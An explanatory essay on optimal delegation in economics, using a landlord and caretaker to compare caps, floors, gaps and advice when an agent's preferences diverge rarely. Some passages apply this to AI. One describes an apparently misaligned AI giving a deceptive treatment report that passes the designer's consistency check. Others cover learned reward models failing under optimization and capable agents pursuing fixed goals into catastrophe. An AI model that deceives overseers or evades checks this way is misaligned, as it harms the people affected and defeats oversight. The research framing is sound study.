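A caretaker who overreacts in both directions needs both a cap and a floor. Suppose he agrees with the landlord about an average year but wants to respond a fifth too strongly to every departure from it, so that y_A(θ) = 1.2θ − 0.1. Forward bias is zero at θ = 0.857 and backward bias is zero at θ = 0.143, so the cap is £9,286 and the floor is £714. These limits cut the landlord's loss from 0.0033 to 0.0017. If he wanted to respond a fifth too weakly instead, she should let him choose freely.

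### When to forbid the middle

Suppose the landlord forbids some budgets in the middle of a range where the caretaker is free to choose. For a state s and a distance h, the landlord rules out every budget strictly between the caretaker's ideal budgets at s − h and s + h. When needs are between s − h and s, the caretaker chooses the lower edge of this gap, and when they are between s and s + h, he chooses the upper edge. His choices in other states don't change.

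Before the gap, her average loss inside the window is

b(s)² + (1 − k)²h²/3,

and with the gap it is

b(s)² + (k² − k + ⅓)h².

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change due to the gap:

k(2k − 1)h²/3.

This is negative if k is below one half and positive if k is above it. It depends on the slope but not on the size of the bias at s, because a gap raises spending on one side of s and lowers it by the same amount on the other, and the two sides are equally likely when the state is uniform. Forbidding a middle range helps if and only if the agent's ideal action moves less than half as fast as the principal's.

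A gap can help because a sluggish agent adjusts his spending too little. When needs are well above average, he spends only a little above average, and the gap pushes him further from the middle than he would go by himself. But his spending then no longer follows the need within each half of the window. At k = ½, the edges of the gap are the amounts the principal would choose for the two halves, apart from the bias at s, and the gain from pushing him outward exactly offsets the loss of responsiveness within each half.

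A cautious caretaker might, for example, prefer to spend £3,000 when nothing is needed and £7,000 when £10,000 is needed, so that y_A(θ) = 0.3 + 0.4θ. Forward bias is negative and backward bias positive throughout, so no cap or floor would help, and full freedom gives the landlord a loss of 0.03. Forbidding budgets strictly between £3,000 and £7,000 reduces the loss to 0.0233. Permitting only £2,500 and £7,500, both outside the range he would choose freely, reduces it further to 0.0208. He then takes the smaller budget if needs are below £5,000 and the larger one otherwise.

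Adding £5,000 to the list would make her worse off. He would take it whenever needs are between £1,875 and £8,125, and her loss would rise to 0.0306, slightly more than under full freedom. This follows from the step formula. When k is below one half, forward bias plotted against the agent's ideal action is a curve that sags in the middle. Replacing two steps with one large step moves the switch to the weighted average of the two old switching states, where a sagging curve is lower than the average of its values at the old states. Dropping the middle one of any three permitted budgets therefore reduces her loss. When k is above one half, the curve bulges upwards and the inequality is reversed, so she gains by filling any gap between actions he would use.

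Melumad and Shibano found this two-action solution for agents whose ideal actions are linear in the state. As Amador and colleagues restate it, the solution requires that the principal's ideal action change more than twice as fast with the state as the agent's, and that the agent want a higher action than the principal does in the lowest state and a lower one in the highest. An agent who meets the first condition but not the second, like the one who wants 40 per cent of the need, gets no choice.

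| Agent's ideal action | Best permitted set | Loss with that set | Full freedom | Advice | Fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1θ | everything up to 0.917 | 0.0023 | 0.0033 | 0.0098 | 0.0833 |
| 0.9θ | everything | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0247 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 + 0.4θ | only 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0208 | 0.0300 | 0.0208 | 0.0833 |

In the bottom row, advice does as well as the best permitted set. The two budgets are the ones the landlord would choose on hearing "below £5,000" or "above £5,000", so she has no reason to break her promise. The promise still helps because this caretaker's advice is unstable by Gordon's test: his slope is below one half, and a small slip can end with him conveying nothing. A fixed menu doesn't change with her beliefs, so a slip today doesn't affect the choice he faces tomorrow.

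The equality depends on symmetry. If this caretaker's wishes rise by £1,000 in every state, so that he wants to spend between £4,000 and £8,000, no informative equilibrium exists. The landlord then learns nothing from his advice, and her loss is 0.083. Her loss falls to 0.04 if she gives him full freedom, and to 0.030 if she limits him to the best pair of budgets, about £3,600 and £8,800. His choice between the two budgets reveals which side of £5,400 the need is on, although she would not believe anything he told her.

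### Bent lines and uneven odds

Straight lines and uniform states make the arithmetic easy, but they hide two further influences on the best set.

An agent's preferred action may change more slowly with the state than the principal's in some states and not in others. Amador and colleagues work out a case of this kind, which one can picture as a decision about an ageing roof. Every degree of wear is equally likely. The caretaker, who is the agent, would replace whatever share of the roof is worn. The owner would replace none of it if less than three eighths is worn and all of it if more than five eighths is. Between those points, the share she would replace rises four times as fast as the share he would.

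The best permitted set lets him replace either up to 7.3 per cent of the roof or at least 92.7 per cent. By direct calculation, the owner's loss is then 0.0165, against 0.0208 if she permits only "nothing" and "everything" and 0.0469 if he chooses freely. Permitting small replacements helps with roofs that are between three eighths and one half worn. She would like partial replacement for those, but the gap between the two ranges keeps him in the lower one. Letting him patch 7 per cent brings these roofs closer to what she wants, though it also leads to some unnecessary patching on sounder roofs.

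Alonso and Matouschek gave a very similar example, in which the owner's ideal action rises linearly across all states. In the newer version, repeating the owner's pattern over a longer range of states produces an optimal permitted set with two gaps, then three, and so on without limit.

The distribution of states also affects whether a gap in the permitted actions helps the principal. A gap pushes the agent's action down in the states just below the switching point and up in the states just above it. If the agent prefers higher actions than the principal does, the downward push helps her and the upward push hurts her. The two effects cancel when the state is uniformly distributed. If the lower states are much more likely than the higher ones, the downward push matters more, and a gap can help the principal even when the bias is constant.

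Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*, give conditions that take both influences into account. They state them for general payoffs. With quadratic losses, their conditions for a simple cap come down to three requirements:

- Wherever the agent has freedom, the quantity F(θ) + b(θ)f(θ)/y_A′(θ) never falls as θ rises. Here F(θ) is the probability that the state is no higher than θ, f(θ) is its density, and y_A′(θ) is the slope of the agent's ideal action.
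- Forward bias is zero at the state where the cap starts to bind and is not negative in any higher state.
- In the lowest state the agent does not want less than the principal does, so that she has no use for a floor.

When the state is uniform and the ideal is a straight line, the quantity in the first requirement has slope (2k − 1)/k, which gives the gap rule again. When the bias is constant, the requirement limits how fast the density can fall. For example, if the caretaker always wants £1,000 too much, a single interval is safe as long as each additional £100 of need is at most about a tenth less likely than the £100 before it.

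The first term, F(θ), always rises with the state. If the bias is small and changes slowly, the second term cannot fall fast enough to cancel that rise. This fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that interval delegation is optimal when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Alignment here depends on the slope of the bias as well as its size, so a bias with a tiny average can still violate the condition if it changes steeply over a short range of states.

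### How the results grew more general

Holmström's original solution covered a uniform state, quadratic losses and a constant bias. Melumad and Shibano kept the uniform state and quadratic losses but let the bias be any linear function of the state, which was enough to produce the two-action set. In 2006 Martimort and Semenov returned to a constant bias and asked which distributions of the state make a single interval optimal. In 2008 Alonso and Matouschek relaxed the restrictions on both the bias and the distribution, and applied the result to the regulation of a monopolist with private information and to the design of legislative rules.

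All of these principals choose a list of actions, but a principal might also use lotteries. For example, any request for £5,000 could lead to a coin toss between £4,000 and £6,000. *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers* (Kováč and Mylovanov, 2009) studies such rules. The coin toss averages £5,000, so with quadratic losses it adds its variance, 0.01, to the loss each party would have from a certain £5,000. This is equivalent to a fine of 0.01 that both parties pay and nobody receives, which economists call "money burning". A delay or pointless paperwork would serve the same purpose. In principle, the landlord could attach such a fine to large budgets to discourage the caretaker from requesting them too often.

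Amador and Bagwell's conditions cover delegation with and without money burning, and payoffs well beyond the quadratic. For one family of payoffs, which includes the quadratic ones, Amador and Bagwell prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They apply the conditions to trade agreements between governments, each with private information, where the permitted set is every tariff up to a cap.

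*Generalized Delegation* extends the same method from intervals to permitted sets with gaps. If a proposed set meets the theorem's conditions, it is optimal among all rules the agent would follow. The theorem also has a version for money burning, and in the quadratic case the conditions are the same. Randomizing would therefore not improve on any of the three permitted sets in the table.

The method also works when errors matter more to the principal in some states than in others. Amador and colleagues revisit the roof example with an owner who cares up to twice as much about mistakes when the roof is nearly perfect or nearly ruined, and the same permitted set remains optimal. Extra weight on states where the agent is free to choose his ideal action does not change the optimal set, provided that a condition like the first one listed above still holds there.

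Such results can also be derived using the theory of persuasion, in which one party decides what another learns. In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) show how to solve delegation problems with tools from that theory. They extend many earlier results and treat new cases, such as a regulated monopolist who must be willing to stay in business. Their translation applies to the family of payoffs for which Amador and Bagwell's conditions are necessary, while Amador and colleagues' method can also apply outside that family.

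### What the results still take for granted

These models assume a continuum of states. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) find that with finitely many states the best permitted sets have a different structure, which approaches Holmström's as the number of states grows. For example, if needs come only in steps of £2,500 and the landlord permits only £0, £2,500, £5,000, £7,500 and £10,000, the caretaker who always wants £1,000 too much has no reason to exaggerate, and her loss is zero. This set has four gaps, whereas with a continuum of states the best set for the same caretaker would have none.

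The agent in these models also knows the state from the start, at no cost. In Ball and Gao (2024), he must decide whether to learn it. A gap in the permitted set can then be optimal for a reason unrelated to sluggishness. It removes the moderate actions that an uninformed agent would choose, which makes staying uninformed worse for him and gives him a reason to investigate. A cap still restrains his bias if he learns that the state is high. If the best cap is low enough to exclude the action he favours before investigating, the optimal set is again an interval.

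Most of this literature concerns a single decision with one dimension, such as an amount of money. Andreas Kleiner notes this in his work extending delegation theory to decisions with several dimensions.

The conditions also rely on the agent's ideal action rising strictly with the state. Amador and colleagues assume this, which guarantees that he takes higher permitted actions in higher states. The caretaker who wants an ordinary budget when his own neglect has caused a dangerous crack violates this assumption. His ideal budget rises with the need in ordinary years, then falls in the state where the landlord wants to spend the most. He will take a larger budget in an expensive ordinary year but refuse the same budget after the crack appears. A single switching state therefore no longer describes his behaviour, and the step formula fails.

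Every cap, floor and gap worked out here depends on the principal knowing the bias function and the distribution of states. Suppose the landlord is unsure whether her caretaker is the cautious one with y_A(θ) = 0.3 + 0.4θ or one whose preferences match hers. If she gives him full freedom, her expected loss is 0.03 with the first and zero with the second. With the menu of £2,500 and £7,500, it is 0.0208 with either, since both switch from the lower amount to the higher at £5,000. Between these options, she should choose the menu only if she thinks he is more than about 70 per cent likely to be cautious.

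A cap does less harm if she misjudges the bias. If she imposes the £9,167 limit meant for the generous caretaker on someone who wants exactly what she wants, it binds only when needs exceed that amount, and her expected loss is 0.0002. Mistakes about probabilities also matter because forward and backward bias are both averages weighted by how likely each state is. He and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that she knows those probabilities.

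## What if the agent agrees in ordinary states and diverges sharply in rare ones?

Suppose the landlord does know the bias function and the probabilities, and her caretaker wants exactly what she wants in 99 years out of 100. How much freedom he should have depends on what he wants in the other year. After a flood, he might want to spend £50,000 too much. If a builder offers him a kickback, he might want to spend as much as she allows on a building that needs an average amount. If his neglect has caused a dangerous crack, he might want a budget ordinary enough that nobody examines it. A cap would prevent almost all of the overspending after a flood and some of it in the kickback case, but it would do almost nothing about the crack, where he is hiding a problem, not overspending.

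### A flood

As before, the building's needs are spread evenly between nothing and £10,000. The landlord and the caretaker agree whenever it needs £9,900 or less. Above that, he wants £50,000 more than she does:

b(θ) = 0 for θ ≤ 0.99, and b(θ) = 5 for θ > 0.99.

If he can spend whatever he likes, her expected loss is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25. If she ignores him and always spends £5,000, it is 0.083. Giving him full discretion therefore triples her expected loss, even though he spends exactly the right amount 99 per cent of the time.

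If she caps his spending at some amount c between £9,900 and £10,000, the cap never binds in ordinary years. In flood years he spends c, because he wants far more. Her loss comes only from the states between 0.99 and 1, where it is (c − θ)², and its average is smallest when c is at the midpoint, 0.995, or £9,950. Spending is then never more than £50 from what she would have chosen, and her expected loss is 0.01³/12, one millionth of the loss from the fixed decision.

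No other permitted set does better. In flood years, his choice between two amounts depends on the exact need only if their midpoint is about £60,000. To get him to choose different budgets in different flood years, she would have to offer such a pair, and the larger amount would be ruinous.

The best cap depends on how probability is distributed within the flood years, not on the size of the divergence or the frequency of floods. It is £9,950 whether the caretaker wants £500 or £5 million too much in flood years. It would still be £9,950 if needs above £9,900 arose once in a million years, because the cap binds only in those years and so only their needs affect where it should be set. If needs just above £9,900 were more likely than needs close to £10,000, the best cap would be slightly lower.

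This follows from the general rule that a cap should equal the average of the principal's ideal actions over the states where it binds. Forward bias is negative in states below 0.99 and positive above it. Alonso and Matouschek's solution assumes a continuous bias, but a bias that climbs from zero to £50,000 as needs rise from £9,900 to £9,901 gives practically the same cap as a sudden jump.

The loss is so small because the flood years in this example all need nearly the same amount. If a flood could instead require anything between £10,000 and £100,000, with every amount equally likely, and ordinary needs stayed below £10,000, the best cap would be £55,000, again whatever the probability of a flood. With floods one year in 100, the landlord's loss under this cap is 0.068, because a flood that needs £12,000 gets the same £55,000 as one that needs £95,000. The loss is still 0.25 under full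 freedom and is now 0.40 under the fixed decision, since a landlord who ignores her caretaker can't adjust her spending when there is a flood. The cap is still the best of the three, but the disagreement is no longer harmless under it.

She doesn't have to set the cap exactly. In the original example, a cap of £15,000 gives a loss of 0.0026, and any cap between about £3,700 and £38,800 is better than the fixed decision.

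### How much divergence can unlimited freedom bear?

If the agent diverges by an amount M with probability p and agrees otherwise, unlimited freedom costs the principal p × M². With needs spread evenly over the usual range, the fixed decision costs 1/12. The two are equally good when

p × M² = 1/12.

| How often the caretaker agrees | Divergence at which freedom is no better than the fixed decision |
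|---|---|
| 90% | £9,100 |
| 99% | £28,900 |
| 99.9% | £91,300 |
| 99.99% | £288,700 |

When divergence becomes a hundred times rarer, the principal can tolerate a divergence only ten times as large. If the rare states also change what she wants, as the larger floods do, the variance of her ideal action replaces 1/12. Giving the agent freedom is then better than the fixed decision when the average squared bias is smaller than that variance.

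The rate of agreement alone is a poor guide to the value of giving an agent unlimited freedom. Suppose three caretakers each agree with the landlord in 99 years out of 100, and in the hundredth differ from her by £5,000, £50,000 and £500,000 respectively. If her loss is the square of the difference, measured in units of £10,000, her expected losses are 0.0025, 0.25 and 25 per year. The first caretaker would be an excellent choice to leave in charge, but the third would be a disaster.

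Something similar happens when developers train an AI system with a learned reward model, which is fitted to data about what people want and then used to score the system's behaviour. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can have a low error on its data and still lead to behaviour far worse than the best available. The main cause is that optimization changes which situations arise, so errors in situations that were rare in the data matter much more. In the landlord's terms, p rises once the agent is in charge. The paper also shows that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a low worst-case loss. The landlord has a similar guarantee if she knows that the average of b(θ)² is small, but she can't work out that average by counting the years in which she and the caretaker agreed.

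Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They show that a principal should be willing to let an agent choose, whatever the options are, only if the two are near-perfectly aligned. She would have to rank the options as the agent does once she learned its beliefs and values. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be worthwhile with much less agreement.

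The landlord does far better to let the caretaker choose among budgets up to £9,950. If the only options were £10,000 and £60,000, she should pick £10,000 herself, because he would choose the same except in flood years, when he would choose £60,000. Herrmann and colleagues treat an agent's reach, meaning the actions open to it, as a separate influence on whether to delegate. A caretaker who wants to spend £50,000 too much does little harm if the account holds only £12,000. More reach may also make divergence more likely, because the agent can bring about decisions that the principal would never have faced.

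### A kickback

Suppose now that in one year out of 100, a builder offers the caretaker a share of whatever the caretaker spends. The building needs £5,000 that year, but the caretaker wants to spend as much as he is permitted. In the other 99 years, the building's needs are spread evenly between nothing and £10,000, and the caretaker wants to spend the amount the landlord wants.

Without a limit, her loss depends on how much money he can reach. With £60,000 available it is 0.01 × 5.5² = 0.30. A cap of £10,000 never interferes in an honest year and reduces the loss to 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. She can do better still with a lower cap c, which gives an expected loss of

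0.99 × (1 − c)³/3 + 0.01 × (c − 0.5)².

The first term is the loss from refusing honest requests above the cap, and the second is the loss from overspending in the kickback year. Their sum reaches its minimum of 0.0019 at c = 10/11, a cap of £9,091. The fixed decision would give a loss of 0.0825.

For a general probability p of a kickback, the best cap is

c = 1/(1 + √p).

| Probability of a kickback | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Fixed decision |
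|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £9,901 | 0.00002 | 0.083 |
| 1% | £9,091 | 0.0019 | 0.083 |
| 4% | £8,333 | 0.0059 | 0.080 |
| 25% | £6,667 | 0.0162 | 0.063 |

The kickback cap falls as kickbacks become more likely, whereas the flood cap didn't depend on the probability of a flood. There are 99 honest years for every kickback year, and a cap of £9,091 binds in 9 of them, because honest needs exceed that amount one eleventh of the time. The average need in those 9 years is £9,545. Adding one kickback year with a need of £5,000 brings the average down to £9,091, the cap. If kickbacks become more common, they count for more in this average and the cap has to fall.

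In a year when the building really needs £10,000, both parties would like to spend more than the cap allows. This is a general feature of optimal caps. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that in high states both the principal and the agent would prefer a higher action, but the principal still gains from the restriction because without it the agent would take high actions too often.

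A cap, which permits every budget up to a maximum, is the best limit available here. In the kickback year the caretaker takes the highest permitted budget, regardless of what else is allowed. In honest years he picks the permitted budget closest to what she wants, so for any given maximum, permitting more budgets below it can only help her.

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner 2018) models a case close to this one. The principal knows only the probability of each possible size of the agent's bias, which is independent of the state. The state is uniformly distributed. The agent learns his bias, chooses one set of permitted actions from a menu of such sets, and only then learns the state. If the principal's payoff is concave enough, as it is with squared loss, she gains nothing from offering a menu, and the best arrangement is a single cap on actions, whatever the agent's bias.

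To fit the caretaker to this model, suppose he has no bias with probability 0.99 and a bias of £50,000 with probability 0.01, regardless of what the building needs. The best cap is again £9,091, because it depends on the bad year only through the average need in that year, which is still £5,000. The landlord's loss rises to 0.0028 because the need now varies in the bad year too. By Tanner's theorem, the landlord could not reduce the loss further by leaving gaps in the permitted range or by offering the caretaker a choice of permitted sets.

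If kickbacks came every year, the formula would give a cap of £5,000, the fixed decision. An agent who always wants the most he can get makes the same choice in every state, so the principal learns nothing from his choices. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes this point about every agent whose preferences don't depend on the state. No interval of permitted actions can elicit his information, and the paper instead studies arrangements in which the principal either accepts his proposal or takes an outside option. The landlord can still use an interval because her caretaker wants the most he can get only 1 per cent of the time.

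About seven eighths of the loss that remains under the best cap comes from the kickback year, when the agent spends £9,091 on a building that needs £5,000. The cap rules out only extraordinary budgets, and £9,091 looks the same as an honest request in an expensive year.

### A hidden crack

The caretaker and the landlord agree except when the structure cracks, which happens in one year out of 100. The building then needs £20,000, and the caretaker wants to conceal the crack. He is indifferent among the ordinary amounts, which run from nothing to £10,000, and he chooses among them with the same frequencies as in ordinary years.

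If the agent may spend anything up to £10,000, the landlord loses nothing in ordinary years. In a crack year, her average loss is the average of (2 − y)² for y between 0 and 1, which is 7/3. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 7/3 ≈ 0.023. Permitting larger budgets makes no difference, because the agent would not use them even in a crack year, when she wants £20,000 spent.

What about other limits? A floor would raise his spending in crack years, but it would also raise it in every ordinary year when little is needed. One can put a bound on what any permitted set could achieve. Since his crack-year budgets follow the ordinary pattern, a budget y that he chooses when the need is θ also turns up equally often in crack years. For each ordinary need, the landlord's loss is therefore

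0.99 × (y − θ)² + 0.01 × (2 − y)².

Her expected loss for a given need θ is smallest when the budget is y = 0.99θ + 0.02, which is between £100 and £200 more than the building needs. Even if some permitted set led him to choose exactly this budget for every need, her expected loss would be 0.0231, compared with 0.0233 when he is free to choose. So no limit on his actions can remove more than about 1 per cent of the loss. Finding the crack would require inspecting the wall, which is a different instrument from limiting his actions.

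A limit on actions works when the bad action looks unusual. To keep the benefit of delegating, the principal must permit every action she wants in ordinary states, and a concealing agent always chooses one of those. For example, an agent who favoured spending £5,000 would behave exactly as an honest caretaker does in a year when £5,000 is needed, so any limit that changed his spending would also change the caretaker's.

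In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this kind of disguise in an AI system that is either aligned with or opposed to its designer. In their example, the designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40 per cent of patients. A new attribute splits the patients into two groups, containing 40 and 60 per cent of them, and the AI reports how many in each group need treatment. The designer can reject any report that contradicts the known total.

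Suppose that everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. The report passes the check because it also implies that 40 per cent of all patients need treatment. The designer then treats everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. With a gain of 1 for each correct treatment and a loss of 1 for each mistaken one, the average payoff per patient is −0.6. An honest report would have given 0.4, and treating nobody, the best decision without the AI, gives zero.

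Fudenberg and Liang control the harm by limiting how many cases the AI can influence. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the AI's only attribute singles out 1 per cent of them, the AI can cause at most that 1 per cent to be mistreated. The landlord could similarly let the caretaker decide in some years and make the fixed decision in others. With the hidden crack this would be a mistake, because the fixed decision is worse than letting the caretaker decide.

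### The uninformed principal as the benchmark

The landlord loses 0.023 compared with one who knew everything, but not all of that loss comes from trusting a caretaker who hides cracks, because a landlord who decides alone doesn't know about the crack either. Her fixed decision is £5,150, slightly above the middle of the ordinary range because of the small chance that £20,000 is needed. Her expected loss is 0.105, more than four times her loss with the caretaker, with 0.083 from ordinary years and 0.022 from crack years.

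The caretaker's concealment therefore adds only 0.001 more to her loss than her own ignorance would, and he reduces her loss by 0.083 in ordinary years. Even if he were hostile and spent nothing in crack years, her loss would be 0.04. If she assumes the crack would never have appeared without him, her loss from deciding alone would be 0.083, still far more than 0.023.

The landlord can tolerate a much larger divergence here than under overreach. If the crack needed far more than £20,000, the caretaker's ordinary budget would be further from the right amount, but so would hers. The squared gap appears on both sides of the comparison and nearly cancels. For small p, delegation and the fixed decision break even when p × M is about 0.29, where M is the distance between what the crack requires and the average ordinary need. At a probability of 1 per cent, the crack would have to need about £291,000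 before the fixed decision became better, compared with £28,900 under overreach. Even then, the fixed decision would be better only because a landlord who decides alone would spend a little more every year as a precaution.

| Rare event, probability 1% | Unlimited freedom | Best limit on actions | Fixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, agent wants £50,000 too much | 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.083 |
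| Kickback, agent wants the maximum | depends on the money within reach | 0.0019 | 0.083 |
| Crack, agent wants an ordinary budget | 0.023 | at least 0.023 | 0.105 |

Every caretaker in the table falls short of a decision made with perfect knowledge, but only a comparison with the uninformed decision shows which caretakers to keep. Fudenberg and Liang also use the uninformed decision as their benchmark, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses it to define catastrophe. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which is set no higher than the best an AI system could do if its behaviour carried no information about its environment or what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a coding agent works on software that manages an energy grid, and the baseline is the grid as people run it today.

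They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes falls below the threshold, even though random or simple behaviour is safe. They also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The flood caretaker is a small example of this, since he is worse than no caretaker when he can spend unlimited money but almost perfect when he is limited to £9,950.

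### Where the cases leave the standard model

The flood is a standard delegation problem with an unusual bias function, but the kickback and the crack don't satisfy the usual assumptions. He and colleagues describe the canonical environment as one where both parties prefer higher actions as the state increases, and the state determines each party's ideal action. In a kickback year the building needs £5,000, as it does in many honest years, but the caretaker wants something different, so the need alone doesn't determine his ideal action. In a crack year the landlord's ideal action jumps while the caretaker's stays within the ordinary range.

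The kickback case fits the standard form if situations are sorted by what the caretaker wants instead of what the building needs. The honest years come first, in order of need, and the kickback years go at the end. His ideal action then rises along the whole line, while hers rises to £10,000 and then drops to £5,000. Amador and colleagues require only the agent's ideal action to rise, so the ordinary rule for caps gave the right answer of £9,091.

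The crack can't be placed in this line because the caretaker is equally content with any amount from nothing to £10,000 and so has no single favourite. In Amador and colleagues' model, the agent's payoff is strictly concave in the action, so he always has a single favourite and dislikes actions more the further they are from it. The theorems about optimal permitted sets therefore don't apply to this caretaker, but the landlord's losses can still be calculated directly, as above.

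### What if losses are not squared?

Squared loss makes an error of £50,000 a hundred times as bad as one of £5,000. This may be about right for a landlord, but other principals might consider large errors less serious than that, or far more serious. The numbers change considerably if the loss is proportional to the error or to its fourth power. In the table, the probability of divergence is 1 per cent.

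| Loss grows with | Divergence at which freedom is no better than the fixed decision | Best cap against a kickback | Best cap against the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| the size of the error | £250,000 | £9,900 | £9,950 |
| its square | £28,900 | £9,091 | £9,950 |
| its fourth power | £10,600 | £8,130 | £9,950 |

When large errors count more heavily, giving the agent unlimited freedom is worthwhile only if the divergence is smaller, and the landlord should restrict more honest requests to guard against a kickback. The flood cap doesn't change, because the middle of the flood range is the best single budget for any loss that increases with the size of the error.

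When losses are flatter than squared losses, a single cap is no longer always best. In Tanner's example, the loss is proportional to the error, and the agent is equally likely to want £1,000 or £4,000 too much, in the landlord's units. The best single permitted set runs from £1,000 to £7,000. The principal does slightly better by letting the agent choose between two sets. The first permits £1,000 to £4,000 and £6,000 to £7,000, and the second permits £4,000 to £6,900. The less biased agent chooses the first because he values the low budgets enough to accept the gap. The more biased agent has little use for low budgets, so he chooses the second to avoid the gap and accepts a lower maximum.

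With squared loss, the gap would spread out the agent's choices so much that the principal would lose more than she gained. Using a gap to separate agents also requires a moderate bias. A caretaker who gets a kickback always spends the maximum, so a gap below the maximum doesn't hurt him and won't deter him.

Tanner's theorems don't cover losses with an upper bound, which can arise when a principal has only so much to lose. Suppose all errors of £10,000 or more are equally bad and give a loss of 1. The expected loss from giving the flood caretaker unlimited freedom is now 0.01 instead of 0.25, which is much better than the fixed decision. When losses are bounded, the rate of agreement does limit the expected loss. If no loss can exceed L, the expected loss from a caretaker who agrees 99 per cent of the time is at most 0.01 × L, however far he diverges in the remaining cases. The £9,950 cap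 is still better than unlimited freedom, but its advantage is smaller.

The cap against kickbacks becomes pointless if the bound on the loss is low enough. When every error above about £4,400 is equally bad, spending £9,091 on a building that needs £5,000 is roughly as bad as spending £60,000, so the landlord does better without a cap that interferes with honest requests. With the crack and a bound of 1, no limit helps, because every ordinary budget already gives the maximum loss. Delegating to the caretaker is still better than the fixed decision, with a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.0925.

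A bounded loss protects the landlord only because divergence is rare. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer's true rewards are also bounded, between −1 and 1, but the catastrophe still happens because the capable agent's mistaken goal affects everything it does, not just one case in 100.

At the other extreme, suppose that any error of more than £10,000 brings an additional loss K, such as bankruptcy or the collapse of the building. In the flood example, this adds 0.01 × K to the expected loss under unlimited freedom. It adds nothing under the cap or the fixed decision, because neither leads to an error that large. The cap's advantage over unlimited freedom therefore grows with K, but the cap stays at the same level.

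The additional loss from a collapse, K, can make trusting the caretaker worse than ignoring him. The building collapses if the crack gets less than £10,000, which happens both when the caretaker conceals it and when the landlord makes her fixed decision of £5,150. If those were her only choices, she should still prefer the caretaker. But she could also spend £10,000 every year, whatever he tells her. This wastes money in almost every ordinary year, for a loss of 0.34, but it prevents the collapse. It is better than trusting him once K exceeds about 32, which equals the loss from an ordinary error of £56,000. Requiring the caretaker to spend at least £10,000 would have the same effect, since he would then spend exactly that every year. This is the only limit on his actions that protects her against concealment, and it makes no use of what he knows.

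## Can advice do as well as limited autonomy when divergence is rare?

A cap works only if the landlord keeps her promise to let the caretaker choose. She could instead make no promise, listen to his requests and set the budget herself. In the flood and kickback cases she loses nothing by doing this, because one equilibrium of the advice game leads to the same spending as the best cap in every state. But in the hidden crack case, her suspicion of a concealed crack makes his ordinary reports vaguer, and she does somewhat better by letting him spend.

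### Requests above the cap

In the flood case, the caretaker agrees with the landlord when the building needs £9,900 or less. When it needs more, he wants her to spend £50,000 too much. He can report the exact need in ordinary years and say "flood" in all others. When he reports an amount in an ordinary year, she spends exactly that. If he says "flood", she knows only that the need is between £9,900 and £10,000, so she spends £9,950. If he asks for £60,000, she treats that as "flood".

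Neither of them can gain by acting differently. In an ordinary year he already gets what he wants. In a flood year he wants as much as possible, and £9,950 is the most any message can get him. Spending is the same as under the best cap, so the landlord's loss is the same tiny amount.

The kickback case works similarly. In honest years with needs below £9,091, the caretaker reports the exact amount and gets it. He sends the same top message in honest years with larger needs and in the one year in 100 when a builder offers him a share. These are the years in which the best cap binds. Their average need is £9,091, so the landlord spends that amount when she receives the top message. Her loss is 0.0019, the same as with the best cap.

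No other equilibrium in which she responds to each message with a single action can do better, because she could reproduce any such equilibrium with a permitted set, and no permitted set does better than the cap in either case.

### Why a promise adds nothing here

Under a constant bias, the promise was very valuable because every order below the cap revealed a need smaller than the order itself, so the landlord would have liked to cut it. In the flood and kickback cases, an order for £5,000 reveals that the building needs £5,000, so she doesn't want to change it.

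Whatever the bias, the principal has no reason to change the action when the best cap binds. That cap equals the average of her ideal actions over the states where it binds, which is also her best response to learning that the state is one of them. The outcome of the best cap is therefore an equilibrium outcome of the advice game exactly when the principal and agent agree in every state where the cap does not bind.

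For advice to do as well as a cap, the caretaker and the landlord must agree exactly in ordinary years. Suppose the flood caretaker also wants £10 too much in every ordinary year. With a cap, the landlord loses about 0.000001, because the caretaker overspends by £10 and otherwise follows the need. As an adviser, he can no longer name exact amounts. At best, he can tell her which of 22 intervals the need falls in, the widest nearly £900 across. Her loss is then about 0.0003, which is still small but about 300 times as large as with a cap.

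Dessein finds that full delegation beats advice when the conflict of interest is small. This result doesn't carry over to the flood example, where there is no conflict in most states and a very large one in the rest. The landlord loses 0.25 under full delegation, about three million times what she loses by relying on advice.

### Equilibria that waste what the caretaker knows

The advice game has other equilibria, some of them much worse. In one of the worse ones, the babbling equilibrium, the landlord ignores the caretaker and spends £5,000. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024) observe in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* that babbling equilibria exist whatever the sender wants.

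There are also partly informative equilibria. The flood caretaker might say only whether the building needs more or less than £5,000, and the landlord would respond with £7,500 or £2,500. When the building needs exactly £5,000, the caretaker's preferred amount is equally far from both responses, so he reports truthfully, and the landlord's loss is 0.021. Any number of equal intervals, up to 100, also works.

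The test from Chen, Kartik and Sobel rejects all of these equilibria, because only exact reporting gives the caretaker what he wants when the building needs nothing. This is a reason to expect exact reporting, but it doesn't guarantee it, since the parties may be used to vaguer language. With a permitted set, the caretaker makes the choice himself, so his knowledge affects spending even if nobody has agreed on what his words mean.

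### Advisers who may have been bought

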